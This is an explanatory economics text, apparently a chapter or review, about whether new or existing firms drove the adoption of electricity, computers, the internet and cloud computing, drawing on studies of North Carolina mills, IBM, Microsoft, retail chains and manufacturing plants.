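Atkeson and Kehoe also made luck five times as variable in the last two versions to keep the simulation smooth, so learning is not the only difference between the rows.

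In this model, the speed of adoption also depends on how fast the economy was growing before the new technology arrived, so adoption is not always slow. In the main simulation, plants in the slow-growing old economy had accumulated nearly 80 percent more know-how, relative to the newest design, than plants later had in the faster-growing one. When the economy started out growing at 3.5 percent a year, plants had accumulated much less, and older technologies fell from 97 percent of output to 1 percent within 30 years.

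The model's most serious limitation is that it rules out the conversion of existing factories to electricity. To compare its results with history, Atkeson and Kehoe treat every electric factory as built in or after 1869 and every steam or water factory as built earlier. But many steam-powered factories were built later, including most of the flour and lumber mills that used steam in 1880.

They also compare the new plants' share of output with electricity's share of horsepower, which unit drive inflates. If two factories produce the same amount, one with a 100-horsepower steam engine and the other with separate motors that total 500 horsepower, the electric factory accounts for half the output but 83 percent of the horsepower. Since unit drive was uncommon before the 1920s, this mainly affects the later part of the curve.

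The model also has no separate role for new firms. The manager who closes an old plant is the one who opens its replacement.

### Conversion in North Carolina's cotton mills

Conversion was common in North Carolina, one of the few places where records of individual factories survive. Damron (2025), in *Gains from Factory Electrification*, used reports from the state's Department of Labor and Printing to follow 714 cotton mills between 1905 and 1926. The share of mills using electricity rose from 5 to 83 percent, while the share using steam fell from 82 to 17 percent. Some mills used more than one source of power.

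Damron compared the change in each mill's performance after it electrified with the change over the same years at mills whose power did not change. Electrification raised output per worker by about 10 percent, with a margin of error from roughly 3 to 18 percent, and multifactor productivity by about 9 percent. This method removes the effect of any lasting advantage a mill already had, such as a good location, but not the effect of other changes that coincided with electrification, such as the arrival of a better manager.

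These gains are well below the 20 or 30 percent that Crocker reported, but they show that old mills could benefit. The gains probably came mostly from rearranging the work. Damron inferred this by ruling out other explanations, because the reports do not describe how owners laid out their mills. Electrified mills had about 7 percent more spindles and 12 percent more horsepower per worker, which explains little of the improvement. They were not significantly more likely to run night shifts, and their products were not measurably better.

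Mills that ran entirely on electricity produced about 10 percent more per worker than mills with none. Mills that combined electricity with steam or water power produced only about 1 percent more, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. The comparison is between different mills, so the all-electric ones may have been better run or more modern to begin with. The result still fits the idea that keeping the old power system limited the benefit of electricity.

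Large, steam-powered mills were the most likely to convert. From one report to the next, a mill that used only steam was about 8 percentage points more likely to adopt electricity than one that used only water. Waterwheels cost little to run, so mills that used them saved less by adopting electricity, and they faced the same switching costs as mills that changed from water to steam.

A mill with twice as many workers as another was about 3 percentage points more likely to convert to electric power by the next report, probably because it could spread the fixed cost over more output. This is hard to reconcile with Atkeson and Kehoe's model, in which the largest plants have the most know-how and give up the old technology last. Size can speed up adoption when an owner can add motors without closing the plant.

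### What new mills and other factories chose

New cotton mills moved to electricity before the industry as a whole did, and after 1915 the great majority opened with it. Of the 136 mills that appeared after 1919, 117 used electricity. Among the 19 that did not, three were existing factories that new owners had bought, five were in towns with no electrified mill, and another belonged to a firm that already owned an older steam-powered mill.

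The timing of an industry's growth also affected electrification across whole regions. In 1929 purchased electricity supplied 77 percent of the power in North Carolina's cotton mills but only 41 percent in those of Massachusetts, where the industry was much older. These figures exclude electricity that mills generated themselves, so they may exaggerate the difference in electrification.

Damron also studied factories in other industries, though their records are less complete. Among 1,140 factories that appear in both the 1915 and 1920 reports, the share with electricity rose from 24 to 36 percent, so the whole increase came from existing factories adopting electricity. Roughly one in six of the factories without electricity in 1915 had it by 1920.

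Electrification raised output per worker in these continuing factories by about 25 percent. Among all factories in the same industries, output per worker was about 72 percent higher in those with electricity than in those without it. Damron takes the smaller gain in continuing factories as evidence that old plants could not make full use of electricity without a major redesign. Part of the difference may instead reflect the kind of factory that chose electricity.

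Access to capital and to a power supply also affected whether factories adopted electricity. In 1915, factories owned by corporations were 26 percentage points more likely to use electricity than those with a single owner. The gap shrinks to 9 points among factories in the same industry and to 3 points among those with similar amounts of capital, so the corporate form itself mattered little. Factories within 30 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant were more likely to use electricity, but those 30 to 70 kilometres away were no more likely to use it than those farther away. Much of the state was still far from any transmission line in 1912, and manufacturers there had to generate their own electricity or go without it.

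### Early gains near hydroelectric plants

If many owners were waiting for cheap power, factories near it should have gained early. Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020), in *Powering Up Productivity*, tested this with published census tables for 142 industries in 134 mostly urban areas between 1890 and 1940. They estimated a separate equation for each census year:

```
Change in log output per worker since 1890
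    = γ × energy use × hydropower nearby
      + industry effect + county effect + error
```

Energy use is the logarithm of the industry's horsepower per unit of output in 1890, before electricity spread. Hydropower nearby is 1 if a hydroelectric plant stood within 70 kilometres of the county's centre and 0 otherwise. γ estimates how the gap between an energy-intensive industry, such as flour milling, and a less intensive one, such as clothing, differs between counties near hydropower and other counties. The industry and county effects remove changes that affected a whole industry nationwide or a whole county.

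In areas near hydropower, an industry at the 75th percentile of energy use gained about 4 percent in productivity by 1900, and about 11 percent by 1920, relative to one at the 25th percentile. The 1920 result is well supported, but some versions of the 1900 estimate cannot be distinguished from zero.

When Fiszbein and colleagues compared industries nationally, ignoring location, they found a benefit only in 1930. They conclude that the main obstacle was the price and supply of power, and that reorganizing production was less of a barrier than David and others had thought. Their evidence shows that gains could come quickly where power was cheap. It is weaker evidence that old factories could reorganize quickly, because each figure is an average for an industry in a county. New electric factories could have raised that average while the old ones did not change.

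The gains also depended on how large factories were before electricity. Fiszbein and colleagues split the county-industry pairs at the median output per establishment in 1890. The table shows γ multiplied by 100 for each half. The units have no simple interpretation, but a larger number means a larger gain for energy-intensive industries near hydropower. An asterisk marks estimates that differ significantly from zero at the 5 percent level.

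| Year | Output per worker, large establishments | Output per worker, small establishments | Employment, large establishments | Employment, small establishments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 4.7 | −1.8 | −5.6* | 18.4* |
| 1910 | 1.1 | 2.9 | 8.2 | 7.4 |
| 1920 | 8.3* | 0.2 | 0.2 | 25.2* |
| 1930 | 9.2* | 7.7* | 3.1 | 38.6* |
| 1940 | 5.3* | 6.1 | 12.4 | 38.6* |

Productivity rose first where establishments had been large, while employment there changed little and the number of firms fell. Where establishments had been small, employment grew strongly, the number of firms rose, and productivity caught up by 1930. Fiszbein and colleagues suggest that large firms faced less competition and kept more of the savings as profit, while small ones cut prices and expanded.

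The rise in the number of firms suggests that new businesses were important where establishments had been small. Elsewhere, the pattern looks more like existing firms improving or consolidating. This evidence is indirect because the tables give only the net change in the number of firms, not the history of individual firms.

### How much was conversion

Converting old factories and building new ones were both important to electrification, but no national figure shows how much each contributed. The North Carolina evidence makes it unlikely that new factories accounted for nearly all of it, as they do in Atkeson and Kehoe's model. Enough old cotton mills converted for Damron to measure the effect, and many factories in other industries converted within five years. New building probably mattered more for the gains from layout than for the spread of electricity, since a new factory could be designed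 around its motors. North Carolina was unusual in having a young, fast-growing textile industry and good sites for hydropower, so its proportions may not apply elsewhere.

The lost records are the returns that individual factories sent to the Census of Manufactures. Usable returns survive up to 1880, and samples survive from 1929 onwards, but the government destroyed those for the years between, which cover almost the whole period of electrification. The published totals do not show how old each electric factory was, whether its owner was new to the industry, or what power source it had used before. Even complete returns might not have shown how many factories changed their layout, because nobody collected comprehensive data on which ones used line shafts, group drive or unit drive.

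## Computers, 1950 to 2000

The records for computers are better than those for electric motors. A market-research company surveyed large computer sites every year, and stock exchanges recorded when each company's shares first traded. Researchers have also studied computer makers separately from the organizations that used computers.

Among computer makers, newer firms repeatedly overtook older ones. *Creative Destruction in the PC Industry* (Bresnahan 2004) describes several waves in which innovators displaced established firms during the personal computer industry's first twenty years. Many computer users were large organizations that had run payrolls, bank accounts and airline reservations on computers for decades, and in the 1990s they were slowly moving to a new kind of system. It is harder to explain why established makers fell behind than why users moved slowly, because a leading computer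 company had more money, customers and engineers than its challengers.

### What a new technology is worth to an established firm

Economists have two well-known opposing arguments about whether an incumbent or an outsider has more to gain from a new technology. Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that a monopolist gains less because the new profits replace its old ones. Suppose a monopolist earns 100 a year and would earn 140 with the new technology. It would gain 40, while an outsider who used the technology to take over the market would gain 140. If the technology cost 60 to develop, only the outsider would develop it.

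Richard Gilbert and David Newbery pointed out in 1982 that a monopolist may not be able to keep its profit of 100. If the technology is for sale and the incumbent buys it, rivals stay out and the incumbent earns 140. If an entrant buys it, the two compete, and the incumbent earns 60 and the entrant 50. The incumbent will therefore pay up to 80 for the technology, the difference between 140 and 60, while the entrant will pay at most 50.

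| | Arrow | Gilbert and Newbery |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent's profit with the technology | 140 | 140 |
| Incumbent's profit without it | 100 | 60 |
| Incumbent's gain | 40 | 80 |
| Outsider's profit with the technology | 140 | 50 |
| Outsider's profit without it | 0 | 0 |
| Outsider's gain | 140 | 50 |

The cases differ in two assumptions. Arrow's incumbent keeps its old profit if it does nothing, while Gilbert and Newbery's loses 40 to a rival. Arrow's outsider also wins the whole market, while Gilbert and Newbery's entrant has to share it. The incumbent can outbid the entrant because competition lowers prices, so the two rivals together earn 110, less than the 140 a monopolist would earn. If the technology were good enough for an entrant to drive the incumbent out, each would be willing to pay 140 for it.

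Gilbert and Newbery's result also requires that buying the technology keeps everyone else out. If a third firm could invent something similar, the incumbent might pay 80 and face a rival anyway. Both arguments assume that the incumbent could run the new business as profitably as anyone else. If it could earn only 100 with the technology instead of 140, its gain over 60 would be 40, and the entrant would outbid it.

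In 1990, Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark gave one reason why an established firm might do worse than a new one. Some innovations leave the parts of a product mostly unchanged but alter how they fit together. A portable fan has a motor and blades, like a ceiling fan, but its designer has to balance size, weight and power differently. Companies tend to organize their departments around the existing design, so their engineers may understand every part and still overlook the new relationships between them. An experienced firm can find such a change harder to handle than a new part that obviously requires new expertise.

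### IBM's company within a company

If old habits are the problem, an established firm could set up a separate unit that works like a new one. Bresnahan, Greenstein and Henderson (2012), in *Schumpeterian Competition and Diseconomies of Scope*, examine two firms that did so, IBM and Microsoft. They argue that such a unit can still run into trouble because some assets belong to the whole firm. A company can build a second factory or hire a second sales force, but customers may judge all its products by a single reputation. Divisions can also share a credit rating. In the financial crisis of 2008, losses in one small unit of the insurer American International Group cut off credit to all its other divisions, however profitable they were. When the old and new markets require different things of a shared asset, owning both businesses becomes a disadvantage, called a diseconomy of scope.

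IBM had already survived major changes in technology. In 1964 it introduced the System 360, a family of compatible mainframes (large central computers), although the managers of all its existing computer lines objected. The System 360 and its successors dominated computing in large organizations. IBM's customers came to expect reliable, expensive machines that worked with the ones they already owned.

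Early personal computers appealed mainly to hobbyists. Office workers began buying them in the late 1970s, largely for spreadsheets and word processing. In 1980 a small IBM group in Boca Raton, Florida, persuaded senior management to enter the market. The chief executive, Frank Cary, gave the group less than a year to produce a machine and let it report directly to him. Any senior manager who objected to its plans had to travel to headquarters at once to defend the objection, and none did so in the following year.

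The group ignored many of IBM's usual practices. It bought its processor from Intel and its operating system from Microsoft, then a company of 32 people. It published technical details so that other firms could make compatible software and equipment, and it sold the computer through the retailers Sears and Computerland. The official forecast was just over 200,000 sales, but the first models sold several million. By 1984 the division had revenues of more than $4 billion, enough to make it the world's third-largest computer company if it had been independent.

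At first, IBM's reputation helped its personal computer business, because corporate customers trusted the name. Arrow's argument does not explain what went wrong later, since personal computers were not yet taking sales from mainframes. Mainframes faced serious competition only about a decade after IBM entered the personal computer business, and it came more from mid-sized computers and workstations than from personal computers.

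IBM's personal computer and mainframe businesses came into conflict over assets they had to share. In a market with many suppliers and rapid improvement, some failures were inevitable. The PCjr, a home computer launched in 1983, had a widely ridiculed keyboard and left IBM with unsold stock. A later model had faulty hard drives. A small company might have considered the PCjr's sales a success, but managers elsewhere in IBM thought such failures damaged the reputation for reliability on which mainframe sales depended. IBM's sales staff also competed with Sears for some customers and wanted the commissions.

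IBM's senior management gradually ended the independence of its personal computer division. The division stopped reporting directly to the chief executive in 1983, and another division took control of its sales to retailers in January 1985. New models then needed approval from across the company, which took time. Compaq, which made cheaper computers compatible with IBM's, was the first to sell one with Intel's 386 processor.

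IBM's next major design, the PS/2, had proprietary internal connections that did not accept customers' existing expansion cards. IBM's mainframe managers liked the design because it would help personal computers use data held on mainframes, but few buyers needed that yet. In 1988 eight rival manufacturers backed an alternative that worked with the old cards. IBM had lost control of the standard for personal computers, and Microsoft gained that control with Windows in the early 1990s.

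Bresnahan and colleagues concede that it would be extremely hard to establish what would have happened if IBM had chosen differently. An independent division would still have faced competitors selling nearly identical machines at low prices. But the history does show that IBM recognized the new technology and knew how to sell it.

### Microsoft and the web browser

A decade later Microsoft was the incumbent. In April 1994 some of its employees proposed making a web browser. Senior managers decided that Microsoft would help Windows computers connect to the internet but leave browsers to other companies. Bill Gates, who ran Microsoft, doubted that anyone could make much money from internet software built on open standards. Microsoft was planning its own online service and expected demand to grow slowly until faster connections became common.

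The browser made by Netscape, a new firm, spread much sooner than that. Microsoft's managers came to see it as a threat to Windows, because programmers might write software for the browser instead of for the operating system. Microsoft set up a separate browser group that grew to more than 4,000 people, and its browser became the most widely used.

Bresnahan and colleagues found that Microsoft's old and new businesses came into conflict almost immediately. The browser's managers wanted to distribute it as widely as possible and support open standards. The Windows managers wanted to offer the browser only with new computers, to encourage sales of Windows. Later, they wanted to keep it from becoming a substitute for Windows. Outside programmers understood these motives, so they had reason to doubt that Microsoft would remain committed to open standards.

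Microsoft's senior managers eventually put the Windows business in charge of the browser, and many of the people most enthusiastic about the internet left. The company continued to dominate personal computer software but had only a minor role in internet search, online retailing and social networking.

Each incentive argument fits part of this history. While Netscape threatened Windows, Microsoft stood to lose its existing profits and responded strongly, as Gilbert and Newbery would predict. After the threat passed, further browser development might have replaced some Windows profits, as in Arrow's case.

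IBM and Microsoft both lost ground in a new market but kept their old one for at least several years, which is a milder form of displacement than going out of business. Two firms are too few to tell how often this happens. Bresnahan and colleagues chose them because their histories are unusually well documented and because both were well managed, which makes incompetence an unlikely explanation. They do not argue that every firm with an old and a new business will fail at one of them.

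### How users replaced their mainframes

Organizations that used computers had to make the machines useful, though they did not have to beat rivals in a new computer market. Bresnahan and Greenstein (1996), in *Technical Progress and Co-invention in Computing and in the Uses of Computers*, call this work co-invention. It includes writing software, redesigning jobs, and changing how an organization deals with customers and suppliers. Hardware historically made up only a fifth to a quarter of a typical large computer centre's budget, so switching systems could still be expensive even when machines became cheaper.

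One study examined the move from mainframes to client/server computing. In a mainframe system, one central computer does nearly all the work, and staff use it through simple terminals. In a client/server system, desktop computers handle tasks such as data entry, while more powerful computers called servers store records and process transactions. Most of the parts existed by the late 1980s, but organizations had to learn how to combine them.

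Bresnahan and Greenstein used surveys by the market-research company Computer Intelligence Infocorp to follow 12,545 establishments that had a mainframe in 1989. The sample covered close to 60 percent of all large-scale computer users in the United States, and nearly 90 percent of Fortune 500 companies had at least one establishment in it. Managers disagreed about what counted as client/server computing, so Bresnahan and Greenstein measured changes in equipment instead.

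| Change by the end of 1994 | Establishments | Share of sample |
|---|---|---|
| Added any server capacity, broad definition | 7,515 | 60% |
| Added any server capacity, narrow definition | 5,316 | 42% |
| Added a substantial amount, broad definition | 5,409 | 43% |
| Removed the last mainframe | 1,857 | 15% |

The broad definition includes all the mid-sized computers and workstations that the computer department controlled, including some that were not servers. The narrow definition includes only machines running particular software. All the shares may be somewhat low, because 2,549 establishments left the survey by 1994 and some may have switched after leaving.

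Established organizations started using servers quickly but rarely finished the move from mainframes within five years. They usually put new applications on servers and left old ones on the mainframe. Total mainframe capacity was still growing in 1994, though more slowly than before. Some organizations ran the old and new systems side by side until they trusted the new one, which could mean paying for two sets of expensive equipment and software for many months.

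Bresnahan and Greenstein compared several explanations for the slow pace. The trade press had expected establishments with the most complicated systems to switch first, because they were the least satisfied with their mainframes. If co-invention was the main obstacle, those establishments should have switched last, because they had the most to redesign. Other possible obstacles were dependence on suppliers such as IBM and resistance from computer departments that wanted to protect their expertise.

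Bresnahan and Greenstein tested these ideas using the software each establishment reported in 1989. They took software from the mainframe's maker as a sign of dependence on a supplier, and heavy use of communications and database tools as a sign of a complicated system. They concluded that complicated and unusual applications held users back, and they rejected dependence on suppliers and obstruction by computer departments as explanations. The evidence against obstruction is less direct, because an establishment that wrote much of its own software might have had unusual needs, a powerful computer department, or both.

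Switching was thus difficult for a different reason than in American flour milling, where owners mainly lost the value of their waterwheels. A company could buy a server while its mainframe was still running, but it had to redesign its work itself because nobody could sell it a finished redesign.

These figures describe only how existing mainframe users changed. The sample leaves out new establishments that started with servers and never owned a mainframe, so it cannot show how much they contributed to the technology's spread. Bresnahan and Greenstein expected new establishments to choose servers more readily, but they could not test this with their data.

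### Computers and the organization of work

In *Information Technology, Workplace Organization, and the Demand for Skilled Labor*, Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2002) looked for the benefits of co-invention in data on individual American firms. They found that computers, reorganized work, and new products and services were each worth more in combination with the others. In an earlier version of the study (1999), they described the new kind of organization, in which ordinary workers had broader responsibilities, managers delegated more decisions, and more teams managed themselves.

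Suppose a firm's output would rise by 2 percent with computers alone, 1 percent with reorganization alone, and 6 percent with both. The extra 3 percentage points arise because the two are complements. A competitor that bought the same computers but kept its old organization would get only a third of the benefit. Because firms pay for reorganization before they benefit from it, their measured productivity may fall before it rises, a pattern known as the productivity J-curve.

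The study tested whether firms with more of one element also tended to have more of the others, and whether firms that combined them produced more from the same labour and capital. Both kinds of test showed that the elements complemented each other, and skilled workers were also more valuable in firms with computers and the new organization. But a talented management team might buy computers, delegate decisions and run the firm well in other ways, so part of the apparent benefit could come from the managers.

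If only some firms reorganized successfully, industries that used many computers should have had clearer winners and losers. Chun, Kim and colleagues found in *Patterns of Comovement* that in industries that had invested heavily in information technology, each firm's share returns and business performance varied more independently of other firms'. They suggest that computers either helped some firms displace others or allowed firms to offer more distinct products. The result shows that firms using computers also faced disruption, but it does not show whether the winners were new firms.

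None of these studies uses the same measure of displacement for computer makers and users. Makers probably faced the greater risk, since a new design could make their main product obsolete, while a bank or airline could buy the new design from whoever sold it. The evidence for this is limited to detailed histories of a few makers and a survey of companies that had already survived long enough to own a mainframe.

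### New listings in the electric and computer eras

Jovanovic and Rousseau expected new firms to be more prominent while a general-purpose technology was spreading. New listings did increase as a share of the stock market's total value from 1895 to 1929 and again after 1977, roughly the periods when electricity and then computers spread.

They also compared new listings with investment in the whole economy:

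```
Ratio = (value of new listings / value of all listed firms)
        ÷ (private investment / stock of private capital)
```

If new listings make up 6 percent of the stock market's value in a year when investment equals 4 percent of the capital stock, the ratio of the first to the second is 1.5. A ratio above 1 suggests that new firms were unusually important, since established firms account for much of the investment in the denominator.

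The ratio was above 1 for much of the electric era and reached 6.7 in 1896. In the computer era it was below 1 for most of the years to 2003, though it rose towards the end. Jovanovic and Rousseau suggest that computers were at first costly for both old and new firms to adopt, and that new firms adopted them in large numbers only after prices fell. The ratio is a rough guide to investment, because the value of a newly listed firm includes everything it has built since its founding.

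Mergers were also more common in the electric and computer eras than in the middle of the century. To estimate how much business changed hands, Jovanovic and Rousseau added the value of merger targets to half the combined value of firms joining and leaving the stock market. As a share of total market value, this measure was high in the electric era, fell, and rose again in the computer era. It does not show whether new firms were buying old ones or the reverse.

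Evidence from the largest firms is mixed. Jovanovic and Rousseau calculated the average age of the most valuable firms, including enough of them for their combined value to equal 5 percent of gross domestic product (GDP). If the same firms always stayed on top, the average would rise by one year every year. It did so in the two decades after the Great Depression, but it was mostly flat or falling in the electric and computer eras. However, for roughly the first thirty years of the data, which start in 1885, the firms' average age since incorporation rose by more than one year per year, so older firms were replacing younger ones during part of the electric era.

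This measure can also depend on a single company's share price. In 1999 Microsoft, incorporated in 1981, was worth more than 5 percent of GDP by itself and was the only firm in the group. A year later its value had fallen, and General Electric, incorporated in 1892, took its place. The average age of the leaders therefore rose by about ninety years, though neither company had changed much.

The most direct test compares sectors. If new firms were mainly responsible for spreading a technology, sectors with more new listings should have adopted it more fully. The relationship was positive in both eras, but very weak:

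| | Electricity | Computers |
|---|---|---|
| Years of new listings | 1890–1930 | 1971–2001 |
| Measure of adoption | Electric share of horsepower, 1929 | Computing share of equipment investment, 2000 |
| Difference in new listings' share of sector value for 10 points more adoption | 0.9 points | 1.3 points |
| Variation between sectors explained | 3% | 1% |

Neither result is statistically distinguishable from zero. The test for electricity covers only 15 manufacturing sectors, so it could easily miss a real relationship. Even so, new listings rose as the two technologies spread, but the listings were not clearly concentrated in the sectors that used the technologies most. Rising share prices or easier access to investors could have encouraged listings in sectors that had little to do with either technology.

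Listing is also an imperfect measure of entry, since most new firms never list and some, like Pfizer, wait many decades. Companies generally listed sooner after their founding in the electric and computer eras. Intel listed after four years. Part of the rise in listings may therefore reflect earlier listing rather than more new firms.

*Technology and the Stock Market* (Jovanovic 2000) reports that the value of the stock market relative to the American economy rose about twelvefold over 113 years. A company that listed in 1896 joined a small market where a few companies could make up a large share of the total. Until the early 1960s the data cover only the New York Stock Exchange, so a company that moved there from another exchange would count as new.

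### The fall in share prices in the 1970s

New firms can affect the stock market before they list, if investors expect them to take business from existing companies. Hobijn and Jovanovic (2000) use this idea in *The Information Technology Revolution and the Stock Market* to explain a large fall in American share prices. The stock market was worth more than a year's GDP in 1972 but 45 percent of it in 1974. The ratio stayed near that level for about a decade, then rose to more than two by 2000.

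They argue that investors realized by early 1973 that computers would transform business, and that incumbents lost value because they resisted the technology. Takeovers could have replaced the incumbents' managers but worked poorly enough that many inefficient firms survived until the mid-1980s. They also argue that the firms that would benefit from computers were still private or did not yet exist, so their future profits did not support share prices in 1973. *The IT Revolution and the Stock Market* (Greenwood and Jovanovic, 1999) makes a similar argument but dates the start of the decline to the late 1960s.

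If this is right, share prices should have fallen most in sectors that later relied heavily on computers. Jovanovic and Rousseau found this pattern among 2,218 firms in the early 1970s. Share prices of newly listed firms were about 30 percent lower by 1975 where computing's share of capital in 2001 was 10 percentage points higher.

The evidence on firm age does not fit as well. If investors expected older firms to struggle most with computers, those firms should have lost the most value in computer-heavy sectors, but they did better there than younger firms between 1971 and 1975. They did worse only over longer periods, ending in 1990 and 1995. By then fewer than half of the original firms remained in the data, so that result covers only the firms that remained. Small firms also lost value relative to large ones between 1969 and 1974, which Jovanovic and Rousseau find puzzling.

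The most obvious rival explanation is the sharp rise in oil prices in 1973 and 1974. Hobijn and Jovanovic argue that computers fit the facts better than oil, greater market volatility or a speculative bubble. Their account still requires investors to have foreseen a great deal, since Intel had introduced the first microprocessor only in 1971.

Share prices did not fall suddenly when electricity began to spread in the early 1890s. Jovanovic and Rousseau think investors may have recognized its importance more gradually. The stock market then also consisted largely of railway companies, so share prices may have reflected little of what investors expected for factories.

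## Chain stores, the internet and rented computing, 1990 to 2015

By the 1990s American retailers were using computers to scan goods at the checkout, track stock and reorder from suppliers. The official census of retailing records individual shops, including those of firms that never listed on a stock exchange, so researchers can see whether existing shops improved or new ones replaced them.

### New branches of established chains

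*Market Selection, Reallocation, and Restructuring in the U.S. Retail Trade Sector* (Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan, 2006) found that virtually all the growth in retail output per worker in the 1990s came from more productive shops opening and much less productive ones closing. Shops that stayed open contributed almost nothing on balance. In manufacturing, plants opening and closing contributed only about a quarter of productivity growth between 1977 and 1987, although that figure is for multifactor productivity and so is not strictly comparable.

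Many of the most productive new shops belonged to large national chains, while many of the shops that closed belonged to firms with no other shops. Foster and colleagues found that the productivity gap between these two groups accounted for a disproportionate part of the growth in retail productivity. Many of the new shops were therefore expansions of existing firms.

Suppose a chain has ten branches with a productivity of 15, and ten independent shops of the same size have a productivity of 10. The chain opens ten more branches of the same size and productivity, and all the independents close. Average productivity rises from 12.5 to 15, a gain of 20 percent, although no shop or firm has become more productive. In a shop-level calculation, half the gain comes from the new branches and half from the closures. In a firm-level calculation, the half from the new branches counts instead as the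 growth of an existing firm.

A chain that grows this way avoids some of the trouble that French cotton spinners had, when each mill owner had to find a good layout or copy a neighbour's. It can work out its stock system and staffing once, then use them in every new branch. It also doesn't have to refit an old building, so it can adopt a new way of working quickly even if its existing branches are slow to change.

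Output per worker also rises when a shop has more equipment or floor space per employee, so part of the chains' advantage may come from spending more on both. Like the manufacturing figures, the retail figures do not isolate the effect of technology.

Whether the chains count as new firms depends on the date chosen. Walmart opened its first shop in 1962, and Jovanovic and Rousseau date the arrival of information technology to 1971. By that measure Walmart was an incumbent, but in 1971 it was still a small regional company and had not yet built most of its shops.

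### Getting online and changing the work

The internet reached existing businesses quickly. *Digital Dispersion* (Forman, Goldfarb and Greenstein, 2002) measured its use at the end of 2000 with a commercial survey of 86,879 American business establishments, nearly all with more than 100 employees. The survey included parts of 921 of the 1,000 largest companies, but the median establishment had 174 employees. Forman and colleagues weighted the answers to match census counts of establishments by industry and location.

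They distinguished basic use, such as email and web browsing, from use that changed how a business operated. To count in the second group, an establishment needed at least two substantial internet projects, such as online purchasing, customer service, technical support, or software that managed operations across the company.

| Use of the internet at the end of 2000 | Share of establishments |
|---|---|
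| Basic use or more | 88.6% |
| At least some sign of more advanced use | 23.2% |
| Two or more substantial projects | 12.6% |

Forman and colleagues knew of no earlier major technology, including steam and electricity, that had reached such varied industries so soon after its introduction. They attribute the gap between the first and last rows to the cost of co-invention. A company could adopt email without changing much else, but to take orders online it had to secure its systems, protect customers' privacy, connect the website to its own records and usually change its procedures.

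Advanced use was most common in company headquarters and holding companies (27.9 percent) and in media, telecommunications and data processing (26.8 percent). In restaurants and bars it was 5.6 percent. Most of the leading industries had also led in computing two decades earlier. This suggests that experience with computers helped, but the study did not compare old and new firms within an industry. It also left out smaller establishments, where most new firms begin.

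Retailing had the lowest rate of basic use, at about 80 percent, and food shops were at only 72 percent. These figures may understate how advanced retailers were, because counting shops would leave out a website that a chain ran from headquarters while its shops had no connection.

### Online shops and shops with websites

Online sales grew much more slowly than internet access. The Census Bureau first estimated them at 0.6 percent of American retail sales, for the last quarter of 1999. By 2015 they had reached 7.3 percent, or about $342 billion, so shops still made the great majority of sales twenty years after Amazon began selling books.

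Established retailers saw the opportunity early. Barnes & Noble, the largest American bookseller, opened its own website in 1997, two years after Amazon. Its rival Borders handed its online business to Amazon in 2001 and went out of business in 2011. A retailer's website could take sales from its own shops, much as Microsoft's browser could have taken business from Windows. Selling online also required different warehouses, which had to send single parcels to homes instead of pallets to shops.

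By 2015 Amazon, the leading online entrant, had a much larger share of American online sales than Walmart, the leading chain, but a much smaller share of all retail sales. Amazon's North American sales of about $64 billion were equivalent to 19 percent of American online sales and 1.4 percent of all American retail sales. Walmart's American shops, excluding its warehouse clubs, had sales of about $298 billion, or 6 percent of all American retail sales. Walmart's online sales were about $14 billion worldwide, which would have been only 4 percent of American online sales even if all of them had been made in the United States.

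These shares are approximate because Amazon's figure includes Canada and Mexico and leaves out most of the value of goods that other firms sold through its site. Amazon recorded only its fees on those sales. Some of these sellers were established shops that found new customers through Amazon, a new entrant, without building much of a website themselves.

The comparison also covers only the two leaders, Amazon and Walmart. Official statistics do not cleanly divide online sales between new and old firms, because the Census Bureau often classifies a store chain's separate online division with the online specialists. Their figures show that an entrant could dominate a new way of selling while incumbents kept most of the market, at least for two decades.

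### Renting computers instead of buying them

An online business in the 1990s usually had to buy enough computing equipment for its busiest day before it knew whether it would have any customers. In 2006 Amazon began renting out computing power and storage, a service now called cloud computing. Customers could rent a small amount at first and more as they grew. In the steam simulations, a technology that was cheap to start using spread quickly because small new firms chose it. Cloud computing provides some evidence on whether that happens in practice.

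SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford University, reports that small, young firms were unusually drawn to cloud computing, while larger and older firms tended to be the first to adopt the other technologies it compared. *Scaling Up to the Cloud* (2024) cites several studies in which younger firms also benefited more from the cloud, but notes that there is little evidence on whether smaller firms did. Age and size are easy to confuse because most young firms are small.

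DeStefano, Kneller and Timmis studied firms in Britain between 2008 and 2015. According to a summary by ITIF (2019), an American technology policy institute, young firms that adopted cloud services had 13 percent more annual employment growth than similar firms that did not yet have the broadband connection that the cloud required. The comparison is useful because firms without the connection could not adopt cloud services even if their managers wanted to. But faster broadband could also have helped firms in other ways.

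The most detailed American evidence comes from manufacturing. Jin and McElheran (2024), in *Economies Before Scale*, used census data on more than 26,000 plants a year from 2006 to 2014. They compared each plant's spending on outside computer services with the value of the computer equipment it owned. That spending includes cloud computing, but also older services such as data processing and technical advice. They counted a plant as young until it was five years old, and about 15 percent of young plants closed each year.

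The table shows how the risk of closing differed between plants when one had about 2.7 times as much of either kind of computing as another:

| Kind of computing | Young plants | Older plants |
|---|---|---|
| Outside services | 4.9% lower | 3.2% lower |
| Owned equipment | 4.6% higher | 10% lower |

These differences are proportional, so a 4.9 percent reduction would lower a 15 percent risk to a little over 14 percent. The estimate for young plants' outside services is the least certain of the four, significant only at the 10 percent level. Jin and McElheran attribute the pattern to uncertainty. A new plant's managers may not yet know what it will sell or how much, and they can cancel a service more easily than they can recover money spent on equipment. Consistent with this, productivity gains from outside services were larger in industries where sales or capacity use varied more.

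Among young plants, doubling spending on outside services was associated with about 0.5 percent more sales from the same labour, materials and other inputs. Older plants showed no such gain on average. Jin and McElheran estimated a gain at least as large for young plants with most of the other statistical methods they tried, though one estimate was more than fifty times as large, which is hard to believe for a typical plant.

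Even the smaller estimate implies a very high return. The average young plant had $30 million in sales and spent $20,000 on outside services, so an extra dollar of services would be associated with about $10 of extra sales. A few large plants may distort these averages, but a return this high could also mean that better-run plants simply bought more services.

The gains for young plants appeared only after 2009, about when cloud services became suitable for large businesses. The American economy also began to recover from a severe recession then, but the recovery is a less convincing explanation because, as Jin and McElheran point out, the benefit of owning equipment did not change at the same time.

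About 70 percent of the young plants belonged to companies with more than one establishment, so a new plant was often not a new firm. The gain from outside services was clearest when an existing company opened a plant in an industry that was new to it. For young plants with no parent company, the estimate was also positive but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Renting computing therefore seems to have helped established firms enter new industries at least as much as it helped independent start-ups.

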